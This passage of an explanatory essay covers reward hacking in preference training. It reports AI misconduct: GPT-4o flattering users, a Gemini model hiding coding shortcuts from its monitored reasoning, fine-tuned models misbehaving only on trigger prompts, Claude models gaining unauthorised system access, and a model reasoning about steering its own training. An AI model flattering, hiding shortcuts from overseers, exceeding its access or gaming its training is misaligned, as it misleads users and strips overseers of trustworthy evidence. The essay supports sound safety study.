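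Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Then responses that score 4 points above the mean are, on average, 2 points better in true quality, and those that score 6 above are 3 better. Expected quality rises half as fast as the score, but it never falls. Since the gold scores did fall, the proxies must also have made systematic errors that optimisation could exploit.

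Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved the result. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

Language model size mattered less in the experiments by Gao and colleagues (2022) than Pan and colleagues' results with larger networks might suggest. Gold scores for the policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy gained less from training because it started out better. Two sizes are too few to rule out a sudden change at a larger size.

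The KL penalty also helped less than is usually claimed. It made training settle closer to the starting model, but at any given distance the responses were no better than those of a policy trained without it, so its effect was like that of stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a developer who sets β still needs another way to find the peak.

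Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on people's comparisons, but they can still overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold model. The second formula above fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic curve in d fitted them about equally well. Correcting the training objective for response length did not remove the effect and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models with a tighter limit on KL distance, relied more on length.

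How much data a reward model needs remained unclear until 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the problem as choosing the best of many responses whose true quality varies at random. If M is the number of comparisons, K the limit on KL distance and σ the spread in quality, they prove that the average gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

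where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound grows with K until K reaches roughly log(pM), after which only more data can raise it. Any further movement away from the starting model then risks exploiting the proxy's errors for no possible benefit.

The justified limit K grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so more data helps little. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by only 2.3. Ignoring p and the small constants, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would require a trillion.

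To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gold score, while a linear function of M explained only 57.1%. Log M itself explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The trend held even when the labels were so noisy that a third contradicted the gold model.

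A developer can't use these results to decide when to stop, because the researchers used the gold model to find each peak. They also selected or reweighted existing model responses rather than training a policy. They name human judgements and policy training as what to test next.

A perfect proxy is unrealistic. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that, apart from trivial cases, a proxy is safe from hacking only if it ranks policies in the same order as the true reward. A reward model that puts even a few policies in the wrong order leaves some room for exploitation, although training may never reach those policies.

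### When a preference is already advice

The argument so far rests on the assumption that people choose the response or clip that contains more reward. Knox, who led the driving audit, and several colleagues have argued that people often judge how good the decisions were instead.

Suppose an agent in a maze loses 1 point for every step it takes before escaping. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the exit, and another shows it taking two steps away. Nearly everyone would prefer the first clip, but a judge who only added up rewards would have no preference, because both clips total −2. The second clip has a **regret** of 4, meaning the agent can now expect to finish 4 points worse than if it had acted perfectly, because it has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The first clip has a regret of 0.

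*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did. It also proved that, with unlimited data, preferences based on regret are enough to identify the best policies, while preferences based on summed reward sometimes are not.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, work out what happens when people judge by regret but the training code assumes that they add up rewards. The fitted network then approximates the **optimal advantage**, which is the return lost by taking a given action instead of the best one:

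$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

Q* is the best return available after taking action a in state s, and V* is the best return available from s. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage.

This mistake does little harm. The advantage equals what an agent would receive, on average, from the true reward plus potential-based shaping with V* as the potential, so using it as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged. It is also as dense as a reward can be, since it scores each step by how good that step was. In small simulated worlds, agents learned faster from this fitted advantage than from the true reward. Developers who collect preferences may therefore obtain a shaped reward without designing one.

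The protection fails if the fitted rewards are all too high or too low by the same constant. Adding 1 to the reward at every step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, so the comparisons can't determine the constant. But in a task that can end, the constant determines whether ending is worthwhile. If some loop has a positive total fitted reward, an undiscounted agent does best by repeating it forever, like the agent on the row of squares. If every loop has a negative total, the agent does best by finishing, even in a task where it ought to continue.

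The researchers compared two uses of the fitted network in 1,080 runs. One agent treated the network's output as a reward and maximised the sum, while the other took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop predicted which agent did better in 73 of them. Adding clips that continue past the end of the task, where every reward is zero, moved the fitted values for the best actions closer to zero but did not make them exactly zero.

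Chat training usually avoids the problem because it treats each reply as a separate choice and never adds up scores over a conversation. If the scores measured ordinary reward, this would ignore everything that happens after the reply. Knox and colleagues (2023) point out that the method makes sense if the scores measure advantage, which already includes later consequences. They offer this as a more consistent interpretation, but did not test whether people who compare chat replies think that far ahead.

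The distinction matters in practice when a developer extends training to whole conversations. Suppose a reward model gives each good reply 2 points and the code adds up the scores. Ten good replies earn 20 points, while three that resolve the user's request earn 6. The assistant is then rewarded for prolonging the conversation, much as a model trained on summed step scores is rewarded for padding its solutions.

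### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

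OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains on several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

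A new term can do this even if the old term's weight doesn't change. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal but 2 points lower on user feedback.

| Weight on user feedback | Answer with the higher total | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Candid | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | Candid | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | Flattering | 0.2 |

With a KL penalty of β = 0.1 and a reference model that assigns both answers equal probability, the candid answer is about 400 times as likely as the flattering one in the middle row. In the bottom row, the flattering answer is about 7 times as likely as the candid one. OpenAI has not published its reward weights, so these numbers only illustrate how a modest change in one weight can reverse a preference.

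OpenAI had tested the changes one at a time, and each had looked beneficial. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI says that memory made the flattery worse in some cases. OpenAI's account is an early assessment and includes no experiment that removed one change at a time, so the feedback signal is a plausible but unproven main cause.

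The tests before the release mostly looked good, though OpenAI's standard evaluations did not measure flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but one measure in such trials is the share of thumbs-up responses. A model trained to earn thumbs-up responses should do well on that measure whether or not its advice has improved.

Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Sophy's engineers faced a similar conflict when their agents scored well but test drivers found them unsporting, and they rewrote the collision penalty within a week. But the drivers' complaint was far more specific. Nobody at OpenAI had flagged flattery in the hands-on tests, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone.

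### The Gemini penalty that reached the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model solved a task properly or took a shortcut, such as tailoring a program to its tests. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

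| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start of training, it took 126 at the end. Shortcuts taken silently rose from about 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Counting suspicious words would have shown a large improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

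In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the model's silence about them. Neither run was used to produce a released model, and the first was small, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

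Sophy's second collision penalty failed in a related way. It applied only when the agent was at fault under a rule, and the agents learned to hit opponents without triggering that rule. Both penalties depended on detection, so training could reduce them by making misconduct harder to detect.

The comparison is weak in two respects. First, the game reported every contact, so the designers could close most of the gap in the racing rule by adding a small penalty for each one. No equivalent signal covers every shortcut in a piece of code. Second, the racing rule judged the collision itself, while the Gemini penalty acted on the model's account of its conduct, which developers rely on to find shortcuts. Test drivers can still see an agent hit another car when it evades a blame rule.

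### Misconduct that spreads to other tasks

When a racing agent exploits its reward, only its driving suffers, because it does nothing else. A language model uses the same network to write code, give medical advice and discuss politics, so a habit it learns on one task can affect the others.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to exploit the reward on coding tasks also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to code. The researchers reduced this wider misbehavior by telling the model during training that exploiting the reward was allowed, a method called **inoculation prompting**. The reward and the exploit stayed the same, but with permission the exploit became something a well-behaved assistant might do.

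Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that this kind of remedy can hide misconduct as well as reduce it. They studied an effect known since 2025, in which a model trained on examples of insecure code starts to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. They trained models on fixed examples, not by reinforcement learning, and then tried three proposed remedies.

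Diluting the bad examples with good ones is the simplest remedy, but the model can still give harmful answers when a prompt resembles the bad examples. Even when 90% of its training examples contained insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When it was asked to answer in the form of a Python string, which resembled the insecure-code examples, the rate rose to 25%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate for Python-string answers was still 22.3%. A similar experiment trained a model on recipes in which every fish dish contained poison. The model gave harmless answers to a question about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers about being bored on a fishing trip were harmful.

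Later training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation had the same weakness. Models could then pass the standard tests and still give harmful answers when a prompt resembled code.

Models trained with inoculation prompting also behaved well on ordinary questions. However, the misconduct returned when the prompt contained the sentence that had permitted it in training, an innocent sentence of a similar form, or even a sentence with the opposite meaning. A developer who instructs such a model not to exploit tests when deploying it might therefore cause it to exploit them.

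The effect was weaker, but did not disappear, when the model trained on text it had written itself or on examples that included reasoning. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks usually has both features, so Anthropic's method may leave less hidden misconduct than these experiments suggest. The remedies lower the rate of misconduct even when a trigger is present, so Dubiński and colleagues still consider them worth using, provided that developers don't take a clean result on standard tests as proof that the misconduct is gone.

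A partial explanation for the spread is that training selects among characters the model can already imitate. Sabotaging a user's code fits a malicious character better than a helpful one, and a malicious character would also give bad medical advice. The triggers suggest that a model can learn different characters for different contexts. A robot policy that starts with random weights has no such characters to select from, which may be the main reason the robotics literature contains no similar reports.

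A model can also cause harm by pursuing a task too single-mindedly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and one in which a model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The company attributes the incidents to failures of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A reward for completing tasks would encourage the second fault if, like a driving reward that leaves out collisions, it had no term that measured the harm. The incidents alone don't show that the reward was the cause, and the models had deliberately been run without their usual security safeguards.

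Some models can also reason about their own training. In October 2026, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that a model called GLM-5.3 occasionally considered, without being asked, how its actions during training would shape later versions. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could also protect bad goals.

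This undermines the assumption, behind every reward in the earlier examples, that an agent's behaviour in training shows what the current reward encourages. Engineers rely on that assumption when they correct a reward and expect the behaviour to follow. If a model chooses an action because of how training will respond to it, good behaviour in training is weaker evidence of what the model will do afterwards. A walking robot's policy can't choose actions this way, because it maps sensor readings to motor commands and has no information about being trained.

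Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for calculating which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several reinforcement-learning setups. The framework could help a team in OpenAI's position find out which of several simultaneous changes made a model flatter its users.

### Remedies

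A **rubric** restores some of the readability of a hand-written reward. The developer lists what a good answer should contain, an AI judge checks each item, and the code adds up the points. But rubrics have the same problems as other weighted sums. Suppose a rubric for medical questions has ten items worth one point each, and one of them is a correct dose. A polished answer that gives a dangerous dose but satisfies the other nine items scores 9, while a brief, safe answer that satisfies six items scores 6.

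The driving audit's check on preference order would catch this error before training. The developer could then give any answer with a wrong dose a score of zero, just as many robot reward designs end the run after a fall. The AI judge still scores each item, so the model may learn to write answers that only appear to satisfy an item.

Reward-model **ensembles** address errors on unfamiliar responses. The developer trains several reward models and trusts a high score only if they agree. Suppose three models give an ordinary answer 2.0, 1.8 and 2.2 points and a strange one 5.0, 1.0 and 0.6. The strange answer has the higher average, 2.2 against 2.0, but its lowest score is 0.6, against 1.8 for the ordinary answer. Training on the lowest score would favour the ordinary answer.

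This works only if the models make different mistakes. If all three learned from judges who overrate long answers, all three will overrate them, and their agreement will be misleading. A 2023 study cited by Aouad and colleagues found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Taking the lowest score also discourages good but unusual answers, as the KL penalty does.

Developers can also collect judgements of the policy's current responses during training and retrain the reward model on them. This adds data where the reward model is most likely to be wrong. If a policy has learned to produce strings of emoji because they score well, a few hundred comparisons that include such strings should be enough to correct the score. The slow growth that Aouad and colleagues proved need not apply here, because their proof assumes that whoever chooses the pairs to compare knows nothing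 about the rewards. They leave the choice of comparisons during training to later work.

New human judgements correct the reward model's mistakes about what people prefer, but not people's own mistakes. The thumbs-up signal in the GPT-4o update came from real users reacting to the model's answers, and it probably made the model worse. As with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, judges may need a better view more than extra questions. In long tasks, where a judge may see only a final report, the judge could also be shown the files that the agent changed and the commands it ran.

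All of these methods still need **held-out evaluation**, which tests the trained model on a measure that played no part in its training. OpenAI's trial with users did not fully meet this standard because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the reward. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added tests for flattery to its release process. It also committed to treating problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good.

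The models that Dubiński and colleagues trained would have passed a held-out test made up of ordinary questions, so evaluators also need prompts that resemble the training data, including its formats and standing instructions. An outside evaluator can't write such prompts without knowing what the developer trained on.

A held-out measure becomes a little less reliable each time a team uses it to change the model. If a team rejects checkpoints until one passes the flattery test, it is selecting for models that pass that test, though much more weakly than training would. Google's policy on written reasoning follows from the same concern. Its developers can use the reasoning to find shortcuts, but they can't reward or penalize the model for what it writes there.
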